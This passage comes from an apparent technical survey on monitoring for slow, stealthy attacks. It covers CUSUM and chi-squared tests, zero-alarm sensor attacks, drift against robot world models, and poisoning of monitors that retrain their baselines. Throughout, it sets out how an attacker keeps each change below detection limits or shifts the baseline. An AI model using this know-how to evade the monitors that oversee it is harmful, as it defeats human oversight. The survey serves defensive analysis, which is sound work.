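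Real monitors make separate checks, so their totals usually jump past the threshold, and no exact formulas exist for them. In their later paper on discrete time, Ramtin and colleagues proved that this overshoot vanishes as the attacked data approach normal data, at least for the normal and exponential distributions. The same three cases then follow, with *D* in place of μ²/2. They also showed that an attacker who adds noise without changing the average can raise the variance by a fraction of about 1/√γ and stay covert. One who changes the gaps between events, such as requests to a server, can change the average gap by a similar fraction. With 8,760 observations between false alarms, both fractions are about 1%.

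### If the defender does not know the size of the shift

All the figures above assume that the defender sets CUSUM for the exact amount the attacker takes. No real defender can do this, so the assumption favours the defender. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) examines what an attacker gains when the assumption fails. If the attacker uses half the shift that CUSUM expects, the allowance cancels the shift on average, so the running total has no upward trend.

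Noise will still push the total over the threshold eventually. In the refund example, a monitor set for $100 an hour takes about 70 hours to detect a theft of $50 an hour, by which time the loss is $3,500. An attacker who steals less per hour can take much more in total before the alarm. The table gives the average time to the alarm and the total loss for three ways of setting the monitor, each with one false alarm a year.

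| Taken per hour | Monitor set for that amount | Monitor set for $100 | Monitor set for $3.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 15 hours, $1,500 | 15 hours, $1,500 | 62 hours, $6,200 |
| $10 | 24 days, $5,800 | 106 days, $25,400 | 28 days, $6,700 |
| $3.50 | 86 days, $7,200 | 234 days, $19,700 | 86 days, $7,200 |
| $1.07 | 206 days, $5,300 | 318 days, $8,200 | 210 days, $5,400 |
| $0.10 | 343 days, $800 | 360 days, $900 | 345 days, $800 |

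With the monitor set for $100, the largest expected loss is about $25,800, which occurs when an attacker takes around $8 an hour. The square-root law doesn't hold for this monitor either, since doubling γ raises that loss by about 80% rather than the predicted 41%. So √γ is the best a defender can do against the worst constant shift, and a monitor built to catch large attacks quickly may do several times worse.

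The last column is more encouraging, because a CUSUM set for the worst amount, $3.50, limits the expected loss to about $7,200 whatever constant amount the attacker takes, apart from sudden large jumps that a single-check test would catch. A defender who cares only about the total loss therefore doesn't need to know the shift. However, this CUSUM detects large thefts more slowly. Running both monitors side by side seems better than using either alone. With thresholds raised to keep to one false alarm a year, the pair would detect the $100 thief within about 16 hours and limit the loss to roughly $10,000 at most.

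Two other papers do not assume that the attack is known. Lubenia and Banerjee (2026), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, assume only that the attacked data belong to a known family of distributions. They design the monitor for the least favourable member of the family and prove that its worst-case delay is close to the best possible when false alarms are very rare. For a family of shifts, the least favourable member is the smallest one, so the defender has to choose the smallest attack worth catching. Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, in *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, study an attacker who tampers with a public signal that several players use to choose their actions. They treat the problem as a game in which the attacker's gain is the defenders' loss, and derive the best strategies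 for both sides, including attacks that best balance impact against detectability.

### Other assumptions that favour the defender

The theorems also assume that the defender knows exactly what normal looks like. In the refund example, the average of one year of hourly records has a standard error of $100/√8,760, or $1.07 an hour. This equals the theft of 1/√γ because an attack that noise can hide for about γ checks is about as large as the error in a baseline estimated from γ checks. If the forecast is $1.07 too low, the monitor set for $3.50 raises a false alarm every 210 days, as often as it would raise an alarm if the forecast were right and someone were stealing $1.07 an hour. The operators would need several years of attack-free data to distinguish the two, and few deployed AI systems stay unchanged for that long.

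The calculation also favours the defender by assuming that observations are independent. If each residual carries over 0.3 of the one before, as in the earlier example of dependent noise, the largest expected loss at one false alarm a year rises from $7,200 to about $9,800, even if the defender models the dependence correctly.

The attacker in these theorems doesn't tamper with the evidence used to detect the attack. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) considers an attacker who does, in a network where several sensors feed a single CUSUM. One compromised sensor and a simple attack are enough to make the detection delay grow in proportion to γ instead of log γ, even when the change that the honest sensors observe is not small.

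A real attacker can also vary how much they take from hour to hour. Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang also analyse an attacker who strikes at full strength for a while, waits for the CUSUM total to fall, and starts again. To keep the average total below a chosen level, this attacker has to limit the length of each burst and wait long enough afterwards. When the attack shifts the mean and leaves the variance unchanged, the pauses have to be at least as long as the longest allowed bursts, so the attacker is active at most about half the time. These conditions are necessary, but an attacker who meets them can still trigger an alarm because noise also affects the total.

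The damage formula's most important assumption is that the first alarm ends the attack. An operator used to one false alarm a year will see nothing unusual in one alarm after 206 days, and may well reset the monitor. The attacker can then take another $5,300 before the next alarm. The formula also assumes a fixed baseline and a single history for each attacker, so the limits change if the attacker can shift the baseline or split the theft among accounts that nobody can link.

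Some assumptions favour the attacker. The thief is assumed to know γ, which a real thief may misjudge, and Lorden's worst case has the attack begin when the CUSUM total is at zero. Neither assumption makes much difference for the slowest attacks. The loss changes little if the thief somewhat misjudges the hourly amount that would maximise it. A theft of $10 an hour, almost three times that amount, still causes a loss of $5,800 against a monitor set to detect thefts of that size.

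### When harm is not proportional to the shift

The damage formula fits theft better than it fits most other harms. For example, a very slight loss of accuracy in a chatbot's answers may do no noticeable harm, but a large error could be serious.

Suppose harm starts only once the shift exceeds 0.1 standard deviations, and only the excess counts. An attacker who stays at 0.035 then does no harm. The best strategy at γ = 8,760 is a shift of about 0.26, which lasts around six days, and the largest expected damage falls from 72 to about 22. As false alarms become rarer, this damage grows with log γ instead of the much faster √γ, because the attacker can no longer shrink the shift towards zero. The classical result therefore applies again. Making a system tolerate small errors reduces the damage more than a better detector could.

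A threshold on the accumulated harm protects less, because even very small errors can add up to reach it, as when a tank overflows. The monitor then helps only if the alarm usually comes before the total reaches the danger level. The delay figures are averages, and some attacks go undetected for much longer, so the danger level should be well above the expected damage.

In their discrete-time paper, Ramtin and colleagues also consider harm per check that is proportional to *D*^ρ, where *D* is the divergence. For ρ between 0 and 1, the largest damage grows as γ^(1−ρ). Because *D* is proportional to the square of the shift, ρ = ½ makes harm proportional to the shift, as in theft, and damage grows as √γ. If harm grows with the square root of the shift, so that even tiny errors do substantial harm, ρ is ¼ and damage grows as γ^(3/4). Their theorem does not cover harm that grows with the square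 of the shift, but the exact formulas do. At γ = 8,760, a shift of 1 then does damage of about 15 before the alarm, while a shift of 0.035 does only 2.5, so an attacker does less damage by moving slowly.

### Attacks that never raise an alarm

The refund thief can't see or control the noise, so an unlucky run of residuals eventually raises an alarm. An attacker who controls the sensors can avoid this by keeping every test value within its limit. Control engineers call this a zero-alarm attack. Murguia and Ruths analysed how far such an attack can push a plant.

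The attacker reads every sensor and runs a copy of the Kalman filter that predicts the readings, so they can compute each residual before the monitor does. They then change the readings to replace the real residual with a chosen one. This removes the noise, so the attacker can keep the residual exactly at the limit at every check for as long as they like.

The largest residual an attacker can maintain indefinitely without raising an alarm depends heavily on the test. With a single signal and one false alarm in 8,760 checks, the limit is 3.7 standard deviations for a test that judges each check separately. For a CUSUM set to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation, the limit is 0.5, because a residual equal to the test's allowance leaves the running total unchanged. For a CUSUM set to detect a shift of 0.035, the limit is 0.0175.

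Murguia and Ruths applied CUSUM to the combined squared residual of several sensors and compared it with the chi-squared test, a stateless test that raises an alarm when this number exceeds a threshold α. If *k* is CUSUM's allowance, the attack can push the filter's estimate away from the plant's true state by at most:

*C*√α in the long run with the chi-squared test

*C*√*k* in the long run with CUSUM

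The square roots appear because both tests limit the square of the residual. The constant *C* depends on the plant and the filter, and is larger if errors fade slowly. For instance, if a tenth of an error disappears at each step, a constant push builds up to ten times the size of one push. CUSUM's threshold doesn't appear in its limit because it only allows the attacker a larger first push, and the effect of that push fades.

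Murguia and Ruths conclude that the chi-squared test allows at least twice the deviation when there are two sensors, the allowance is close to its minimum of 2, and the false-alarm rate is between 1% and 10%. Their formula gives a factor between 1.5 and 2.1, so they seem to have left out the square root. The factor grows as false alarms become rarer, reaching about 3 when one check in 8,760 gives a false alarm. In their simulation of a chemical reactor with three sensors, a 2% false-alarm rate and a less strict allowance of 6, the factor was only 1.28.

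These limits apply only to plants in which errors fade on their own. When the attacker replaces the real residuals, the filter can no longer correct its estimate. If the plant is unstable, like a balancing robot, the error can grow without limit while the monitor raises no alarm. In a water tank, an error in the level doesn't fade or grow by itself, so a constant push increases it by the same amount at every step, and CUSUM slows the attack but can't stop it.

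Keeping CUSUM's running total secret gives little protection. Murguia and Ruths count it as an advantage that their attacker needs the exact total, which never travels over the network, but the attacker needs it only for the larger first push. An attacker who skips that push and holds every squared residual at the allowance leaves the total unchanged, whatever it was, and causes the same deviation in the long run.

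A lack of false alarms can reveal a zero-alarm attack, which never triggers the detector, but this takes a long time if false alarms are rare. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of 60 checks in a row without an alarm is less than 1 in 20. At one false alarm a year, operators would need about three years without an alarm to be as confident. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) compares zero-alarm attacks with hidden attacks, which trigger alarms at exactly the usual rate. The test doesn't limit the size of the residual when an alarm is triggered, so a hidden attack can in theory use those moments to push the plant arbitrarily far.

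In their simulations, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the set of states a hidden attack could reach grew noticeably only when the test values that triggered its alarms were about 10 times the threshold or more. With two sensors, noise alone would produce a value that large about once in ten trillion checks. A monitor that records the size of each alarm, and treats very large ones differently from marginal ones, would expose that version of the attack immediately.

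## Experiments with a baseline that stays fixed

The limits on zero-alarm attacks come from formulas that assume a linear plant and well-behaved noise. Urbina and colleagues measured what an undetected attacker could do to real equipment. They attacked the room-sized water-treatment plant described earlier, then repeated the experiment on recordings from a working water utility and in simulations of a power grid. Their monitors used fixed baselines, which were models of normal operation that they fitted before the attacks and did not update during them.

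### Scoring a monitor that the attacker can evade

The group first tested attacks that took no account of the monitor. The stateful test caught all of them, including several random attacks and the pump attack that the stateless test missed.

This monitor detected none of the covert attackers who then lowered the pH below 5, although its linear model was more elaborate than the one that had scored 100%.

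Security researchers usually compare detectors with a ROC curve, which plots the share of attacks detected against the share of false alarms as the threshold changes. This comparison works only if the attacks stay the same when the threshold changes. An adaptive attacker designs a new attack to evade each threshold, so the curve shows zero detections at every false alarm rate, whether the monitor is good or bad. Urbina and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting undetected deviation against the time between false alarms.

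Each threshold gives one point on that plot. The group finds the time between false alarms by running the plant without an attack and dividing the length of the run by the number of alarms. They find the deviation by working out the most harmful false value an attacker could report at each step without triggering an alarm. As in the zero-alarm attacks, the attacker can use the full threshold at every step against a stateless test, but only the allowance against CUSUM after the first push. The fitted models stay fixed, but each prediction starts from readings the attacker has already falsified, so the false changes can add up.

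Detection scores can mislead even when the attacker knows nothing about the monitor. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors on recordings of 41 attacks on the same water plant. One was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and flags whatever it reproduces badly. It found only 5 of the 41 attacks but scored 0.72 out of 1 on F1, a standard measure that combines precision with the share of attack data detected. One long attack made up more than 40% of the attack data, so a detector that found it could miss most of the others and still score well.

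### Stateful and stateless tests on real equipment

Urbina and colleagues' clearest comparison used a water tank. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. To cause an overflow, an attacker who makes the reported level rise too slowly needs the real level to be 0.3 metres above it when the inlet closes. The group ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. With the stateless test, the attacker could spill water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. CUSUM prevented a spill with a threshold that gave 170 minutes between false alarms.

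That is still more than eight false alarms a day from one tank. The figure is rough, because the attack-free run lasted eight hours and would have contained only about three false alarms at that rate.

At the water utility, the group recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic from over 100 controllers. Nobody attacked the utility. The group replayed the recordings and calculated how far an attacker could falsify a measurement within ten minutes. CUSUM again limited the attacker to a smaller deviation for the same time between false alarms.

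Some of the utility's signals rose and fell almost together. A model that used one of these signals to help predict another allowed less deviation than a model of one signal alone, assuming that the attacker can falsify only one of the two signals.

In the power-grid simulations, the attacker controlled equipment that keeps the grid's frequency near 60 hertz. CUSUM did better here too, except at thresholds below its own allowance, where false alarms came every two or three seconds. The choice of model mattered even more, and models that used the control commands as well as the readings cut the attacker's deviation to about a tenth. If the controller added up past errors and corrected for them, the attacker could disturb the frequency only briefly, even without an alarm. Even a brief disturbance can be serious, since a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators.

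Umsonst and Sandberg (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, used the same metric on a small device with two heaters that a controller held near 40°C. They compared a stateless test with a stateful one, an exponentially weighted moving average, and set both for one false alarm every 20 checks. An attacker who stayed below the threshold could heat the device by 18°C under the stateless test but by only 3.6°C under the stateful one. This fivefold difference is larger than the 3.5-fold difference they had predicted from theory. They set the thresholds by assuming that the noise was independent and normally distributed, which they say is typically not true of real systems, so the two tests may not have had exactly the same false-alarm rate.

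For this attack to work, the attacker first had to listen to the sensors and work out the controller's internal state. Umsonst and Sandberg found that adding a little random noise to that state prevented this. The attack then triggered an alarm almost immediately, while normal operation hardly changed. The state was also hard to work out when the controller added up past errors, and the attack again triggered alarms. However, the temperature rose by 14°C in that experiment, so adding up past errors, which limits attacks on a plant's controls, can make false sensor readings more harmful.

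These experiments consistently support stateful tests, but they cover only monitors with frequent false alarms. Umsonst and Sandberg's tests would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds, and the longest interval between false alarms in Urbina and colleagues' study was about three hours. Neither study measured what an attacker could do in weeks against a monitor that raises one false alarm a year.

### Robots with slowly corrupted observations

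The monitors at the water plant predicted a few quantities whose physics engineers understand well. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) instead tested a learned baseline on four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant) that had learned to move by trial and error. Hong trained a separate neural network, called a world model, to predict each robot's next observation from its current observation and action. The residual was the squared error of that prediction.

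Each run lasted 1,000 steps. The first 300 were clean and showed how large the residuals normally were. After that, Hong added an offset to the robot's velocity readings that grew by a fixed amount at every step. The experiment covered 16 drift rates, with 80 runs for each combination of robot, detector setting and rate. One family of detectors smoothed the residuals and measured how far they rose above their earlier average. A second tested for an increase in their variance, and a third tested for several consecutive residuals above the 95th or 99th percentile of the clean ones.

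All three detector families had a sharp threshold. They almost never detected drift below a certain rate, and almost always detected it slightly above that rate. The threshold depended on the detector's settings and on the robot. In HalfCheetah, it ranged from about 0.0003 to 0.004 per step. Within one robot, a simple formula could usually predict the threshold from the settings, but no single formula worked well for all four robots. The world model's accuracy didn't predict the threshold either. Hopper had the smallest normal prediction error but the highest threshold.

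The sharp threshold partly reflects the length of the runs. The offset grows throughout a run, so a drift too slow to detect in 700 steps might be obvious after 7,000. For a robot that works for weeks, the threshold rate would probably be much lower, provided its normal behaviour stayed the same. An attacker could respond by stopping the drift once the offset was large enough to be useful, but Hong did not test this.

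Hong also compared world models of three sizes and found that size made no noticeable difference to the threshold. At the water plant, by contrast, a more detailed model nearly doubled the time an attacker needed. But in HalfCheetah, the largest world model's errors were only about a quarter smaller than the smallest model's. The experiment may have missed an effect of that size, because the drift rates tested were on average a factor of 1.8 apart, though closer near the expected thresholds.

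### False alarms and falls

In Walker2d, the detectors raised an alarm in 12% to 44% of runs even when the drift was close to zero. If those alarms came at a constant rate, the time between false alarms was roughly 1,200 to 5,500 steps. After correcting for false alarms, Hong found about the same threshold, 0.002 per step, for every setting of the smoothing detector. The settings that had seemed more sensitive were mostly raising more false alarms.

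CUSUM did far worse, raising alarms in over 95% of clean runs. Hong concludes that it is fundamentally unsuited to this kind of residual, because the world model's errors change over time even without an attack. That conclusion is too strong, because Hong reports neither the allowance nor the threshold, and both strongly affect the false alarm rate. Even a correctly set CUSUM with 1,000 checks between false alarms on average would raise one in about half of clean 700-step runs. To keep false alarms to 5% of runs, it would need an average of about 14,000 checks between them.

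Other experiments give mixed support to Hong's explanation. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) found that a fully trained world model's errors stayed largely flat, so a simple threshold was enough to detect abnormal situations. If errors are that stable, CUSUM should also work.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, found the opposite in simulated spacecraft landings. They scored detectors by how often a step with a fault looked more abnormal than a clean step at the same point in the flight, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over nine kinds of fault, CUSUM scored 0.495. Its running total also tended to be higher late in a clean flight than early. A spacecraft behaves differently while descending than after landing, so a single average cannot describe both phases. Predicting each phase separately might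 help, much as predicting Mondays separately would for the customer-service chatbot.

One of the nine faults was a gradual drift in how the spacecraft responded to its engines. The best detector scored 0.869 on it, but its alarm came after an average of 326 steps. Mittag and colleagues counted a run without an alarm as 334 steps, the maximum, so most runs probably had no alarm. They had set the threshold at the highest score in a set of clean data, which avoided false alarms but made the detector very slow. Another detector, which summarised recent readings, scored 0.799 but raised its alarm after 81 steps on average. With the better-scoring detector, a threshold low enough to flag 95% of the faulty steps would also have flagged 49% of the clean ones.

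Hopper, a one-legged robot, often fell before any detector raised an alarm. When the offset grew by 0.05 per step, the robot fell after an average of 25 steps, and no detector raised an alarm. Hong estimates that the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. The drift did not cause some of the falls, since about half of the runs ended in a fall even when the drift was close to zero. The timing problem is still real, and it also affects detection of the engine attack in *ConfGuard*. If a few corrupted readings are enough to cause harm, a test that adds up evidence may not have time to detect the attack, and the system needs another safeguard, such as a limit on its actions.

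None of these robots faced an adaptive attacker. Hong's drift grew at the same rate whatever the detector did, and Mittag and colleagues simulated faults. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) trained attacks that alter an agent's observations to do harm while keeping their statistical detectability below a chosen limit. These attacks were much harder to detect than earlier ones, both for automated detectors and for people in a small study. Hong's detectors would therefore probably do worse against a capable attacker than his thresholds suggest.

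### Oscillating drift

Hong claims that no detector can find drift that oscillates. In this experiment, the offset followed a sine wave with a period of 100 steps. Detection rates were indistinguishable from zero for every robot, detector family and intensity. Hong argues that this happens because positive and negative deviations cancel, so the residuals contain no information about the drift.

The comparison with steady drift is unfair because the same intensity setting, ε, allows a much larger offset in steady drift. The offset there is ε*t* after *t* steps, which reaches 700ε by the end of a run, whereas in oscillating drift it never exceeds ε. At ε = 0.01, the steady offset could therefore reach 7, but the oscillating one only 0.01. Hong reports that at this setting, steady drift raised the power of HalfCheetah's prediction errors to about 200 times its normal level, while oscillating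 drift left it at 0.8 times.

The strongest oscillation in the experiment had a peak of 0.5. The table compares this with the offset that steady drift at the detection threshold would reach by the end of a full run. The ranges cover different settings of the smoothing detector.

| Robot | Threshold for steady drift, per step | Offset after 700 steps at that rate | Peak of the strongest oscillation |
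|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.21–2.8 | 0.5 |
| Hopper | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4 | 0.5 |
| Walker2d | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.21–2.1 | 0.5 |
| Ant | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 | 0.5 |

For the least sensitive settings, even the strongest oscillation was smaller than the offset that a barely detectable steady drift could reach, so missing it is weak evidence that oscillation itself is harder to detect. For the most sensitive settings in three of the robots, the oscillation was larger than that offset, so oscillating drift may be harder to detect there. However, the low thresholds at those settings may partly reflect false alarms.

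Cancellation is also a doubtful explanation. The residual is a squared error, so a deviation in either direction tends to increase it, and the percentile detector does no averaging that could cancel deviations out. The near-zero detection rate for Walker2d is odd as well. If detectors raise alarms in at least 12% of its runs with almost no drift, they should raise them in about as many runs with an oscillation they can't detect. The rate would make sense if Hong had subtracted the false alarms first, but the description of this experiment mentions no such correction.

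The experiment does show that these detectors missed small oscillations with a period of 100 steps. Testing the broader claim would require comparing steady and oscillating drift with the same peak or the same average size. Oscillation would also be of limited use to many slow attackers. An attacker who wants a tank to overflow, for example, needs the error to build up in one direction, and an offset that keeps returning to zero undoes much of its own effect.

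### Consistency between camera frames

Driving systems can use a much shorter baseline, the previous camera frame. Roads and vehicles change little in a twentieth of a second, so a sudden change in what a system perceives is suspicious. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) measured the similarity between the sets of objects detected in successive frames for cars that share their laser-scanner data. It was around 0.8 in normal driving and usually fell below 0.3 under three standard attacks.

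In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to detect attacks by comparing two successive frames from three cameras with overlapping views. They used a driving simulator and three attacks, which blurred the images, added ghost objects or distorted the colours. The attacks cut a driving system's score by up to 99%, and distorting about two of the simulator's 20 frames a second was sometimes enough to cause dangerous driving. The detector made no errors on 4,450 test examples from a route not used in training.

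That perfect score is weaker evidence for checking frame-to-frame consistency than it seems. The network had trained on labelled examples of the same three attacks, much as signature detection relies on known patterns. In some test examples, both frames were under attack, so the detector probably recognised the distortions themselves as well as changes between frames. Sahu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

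An attack that persists or changes smoothly can pass a consistency check. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) found that misleading patches in a scene fooled driving models for six to eight frames in a row. A rule that accepts any result repeated over three to five successive frames would accept the error. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a fixed pattern for a vehicle so that the pattern's effect grows steadily as another car passes. The passing car's software detects a plausible but false movement into its lane. In tests on recorded driving data, the attack led to hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases.

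Both attacks are over within seconds. A slow attack could make far smaller changes per frame. Suppose an attacker shifts a car's estimate of its position in the lane by 30 centimetres over two weeks, and the car drives for an hour a day. At 20 frames a second, the car processes about a million frames, so the estimate moves by about 0.3 micrometres per frame. Even frames ten seconds apart would differ by only 0.06 millimetres, which no camera system could distinguish from noise. Comparing the estimate with a fixed reference, such as a surveyed landmark, would reveal the full 30 centimetres.

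### How a fixed baseline goes stale

A reference from two weeks ago is useful only if normal behaviour has not changed since. Koistinen and colleagues trained a model on a week of normal operation at the water plant in 2015 and set its threshold for about one false alarm every three hours. It detected 20 of the 41 attacks from that year. On six attack-free days from 2017, the model raised three to four false alarms an hour, about ten times as many as intended. The same few sensors kept causing them, which suggests that those sensors' normal readings had shifted.

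The group's test used only the increase in the abnormality score from one ten-second window to the next, so it was less sensitive to slow shifts. A test designed for slow attacks would probably have deteriorated more over time. With the settings from the earlier example, a lasting shift of half a standard deviation triggers a CUSUM alarm about every 31 checks. At one check every ten seconds, a single shifted sensor would cause an alarm roughly every five minutes.

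Koistinen and colleagues then tried resetting the 2015 model's threshold with data from 2017 and, separately, training a new model on the 2017 data. Both repairs brought false alarms on recordings from 2019 back to the intended rate, but neither detected the attacks in those recordings effectively. The evidence is limited because the 2019 recordings cover only two periods of about four hours, with six attacks in one and five in the other. The group suspects that the plant's configuration had changed. Even so, if false alarms stop after a threshold is reset, that doesn't show that the monitor still detects attacks. Operators could check by staging a few harmless test attacks.

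*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends monitoring for changes in operating conditions and, after a change, suspending decisions about anomalies and retraining on data from the new conditions. This avoids many false alarms after harmless changes, but the monitor can't detect attacks during the pause, and retraining can teach it to treat an attack's effects as normal. Operators can reduce this second risk by retraining immediately only after changes they planned, such as replacing a pump, and investigating any other change before retraining.

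The main benefit of a fixed baseline is that the attacker cannot move it, so any continuing drift will eventually stand out, however slow. Ordinary wear will stand out too, so someone has to find out why each lasting shift occurred before deciding whether to accept it as normal.

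## Experiments in which the attacker shifts the baseline

Normal behaviour changes over time, so many operators retrain their monitors on recent data instead of keeping a fixed baseline. They rarely have time to check the data by hand, so they usually include every reading that raised no alarm. Baseline poisoning exploits this practice and requires only the ability to add new data, not access to the monitor or its records.

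Suppose a monitor predicts each reading with an exponentially weighted average that gives the newest reading a weight of 0.1. An attacker raises the readings by 0.001 standard deviations at every check. The average lags about ten checks behind, so the residual stays near 0.01 standard deviations, which is small enough for CUSUM's allowance to cancel. After 10,000 checks the readings are ten standard deviations too high, and the residual is still 0.01. The √γ limit on damage doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the baseline doesn't move.

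### How fast an attacker can move an average

The simplest updating baseline is an average of past readings. The monitor accepts a new reading if it lies within a distance θ of the average, and then includes it in the average. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved that the attacker's best strategy is to send a reading exactly θ away from the current average, in the direction of the planned attack, and repeat this from each new average.

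If the monitor starts with *n* readings and never forgets any, the first attack reading moves the average by θ/(*n*+1), the next by θ/(*n*+2), and so on. After *i* attack readings, the total is

θ × [1/(*n*+1) + 1/(*n*+2) + … + 1/(*n*+*i*)] ≈ θ ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

If each new reading counts for less than the one before, the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance they want to move the average, a result Nelson and Joseph reached in 2006. But if the monitor gives every new reading the same weight, 1/*n*, each attack reading moves the average by θ/*n*. After *i* readings the average has moved by θ*i*/*n*, so the effort grows only linearly with the distance.

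With *n* = 1,000, an attacker needs 1,000 × (e⁵ − 1), or about 147,000, readings to move the average by 5θ in the first case and 5,000 in the second. A plain moving window, which drops its oldest reading whenever a new one arrives, is weaker than either. During an attack, the oldest readings are the furthest from the attacker's target, so replacing them moves the average further. Kloft and Laskov treat the window as essentially equivalent to constant weighting, but a step-by-step calculation for this example gives about 2,700 readings, if the window starts with clean readings centred on the original average.

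| How the monitor averages | Readings needed to move the average by 5θ | Time at one reading every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every reading for ever, starting with 1,000 | 147,000 | 2.8 years |
| Gives each new reading a weight of 1/1,000 | 5,000 | 35 days |
| Averages the latest 1,000 readings | 2,700 | 19 days |

Keeping every old reading at full weight is a poor solution, because it defeats the purpose of updating the baseline. After a year of readings, the monitor would need another year to move its baseline halfway to a new normal, even if the change was harmless and the monitor accepted every new reading.

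Kloft and Laskov also examined a rule that seems harder to exploit. Each new reading replaces the most similar stored one, which should keep the stored readings varied. The attacker has to calculate which stored reading to displace at each step. In the simulations, the average still moved at a constant rate, and it moved faster than with constant weighting when each reading consisted of many measurements.

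An operator can slow all of these attacks with a larger *n*, or with a limit on how far the baseline may move in a day. Either measure also makes the baseline adjust more slowly to harmless change. If ordinary wear can shift readings by 0.05θ a day, a lower limit would cause false alarms, but an attacker who shifts readings at that same rate can move them by 5θ in 100 days. A limit therefore gives other checks time to find the attack, and is of little use without them.

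### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

The figures above assume that every new reading comes from the attacker. On a busy website, most requests come from ordinary visitors, and these pull the average back towards its original position. Let ν be the attacker's share of the data and *D* the distance the average has moved, measured in units of θ. An attack request pushes the average forward by 1/*n*, and an ordinary one pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)*D*, so the expected distance can never exceed

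*D* = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who sends 5% of the requests can move the average by only 0.053θ, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by θ takes half of all requests, and moving it by 5θ takes 83%. This is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on how fast the average moves, which would still let an attacker move it far given enough time.

Kloft and Laskov tested the formula on 2,950 real web requests and 69 attacks from 20 classes. They generated the attacks with Metasploit, a standard security testing tool. When the attacker controlled all new data, the number of requests needed to succeed never exceeded 35% of the 250 in the original training set. When the attacker controlled only part of the new data, the formula predicted that they would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation of one attack with a predicted share of 15.2%, the attack failed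 at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

These shares are low because the attacks were already close to normal. The typical attack in each class lay only 0.06θ to 0.18θ outside the accepted region, so a small shift in the average was enough to include it. Describing the requests in a way that put attacks further from normal ones would have raised the share the attacker needed.

The bound also depends on the monitor accepting ordinary requests. If the average moves far enough for the monitor to reject some of them, the attacker's share of the accepted data rises, and the average moves faster. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the operator restore a safe copy of the baseline and suspend updating when false alarms exceed a set rate. With a limit of 0.5% false alarms, the bound for an attacker with 5% of the traffic rises only from 0.053θ to 0.058θ. They suggest holding new data back, for instance for 24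 hours, so that the operator can measure the false-alarm rate before the monitor learns from the data.

An attacker could also exploit that safeguard by sending enough junk to trigger alarms and keep updating switched off until the saved baseline is out of date. Kloft and Laskov leave this attack out of their analysis.

Monitors that compare each system with its own past have a more basic problem, because their baselines include no data from ordinary users to offset the attacker's. An attacker who controls an engine's sensors supplies all of that engine's new data, as does an attacker who owns an account whose history serves as its baseline. In both cases the attacker's share of the new data, ν, is 1 and the bound disappears. Pooling data from many engines or users would restore the bound but lose the sensitivity that made individual histories attractive.

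### Network traffic and robust averages

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested three ways of poisoning a detector for backbone networks, the high-capacity links at the core of the internet. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns in how traffic on different links rises and falls together, and it raised an alarm when traffic fitted none of them. The attacker added junk traffic along the route of a planned denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with data. Once the detector was retrained on this traffic, large swings on that route looked like one of the normal patterns.

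In early tests of this approach, the detector missed 4% of attacks after training on clean data, and 24% once the attacker had added an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links. Spreading the poison over several rounds of retraining made it harder to notice. With an increase of only 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading the detector after three weeks.

The defence replaced PCA with a robust alternative that gives outlying readings less influence. The new detector resisted the poisoning and also raised far fewer false alarms than the poisoned original. Using more patterns in ordinary PCA did not help.

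Robust methods such as the median work only while most readings are genuine. The median of 30 readings stays within the range of the genuine ones if the attacker supplies fewer than 15, but an attacker who supplies more than half can set it to any value the monitor will accept. A robust average is therefore a good defence on a shared network, where most traffic is genuine, but on a single machine an attacker can come to supply more than half of the readings just by continuing the attack.

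### Neural detectors that retrain on their own data

An attacker can easily shift an average because it is a single number that moves independently of everything else. A neural network that has learned how several sensors vary together might be harder to shift, since a false tank level also has to agree with the flow into the tank. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested this with autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce normal data, on recordings from the water-treatment plant described earlier.

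Their attacker controlled the readings of the attacked sensor, knew everything about the detector, and wanted it to accept one particular attack. In the simpler of their two methods, the attacker started from normal readings and tried a sequence halfway towards the attack. If the sequence raised an alarm, the attacker tried a smaller step. Otherwise, the detector retrained on the sequence, and the attacker took the next step from there. The poisoned detector also had to keep accepting normal data, so that operators would not notice a rise in false alarms.

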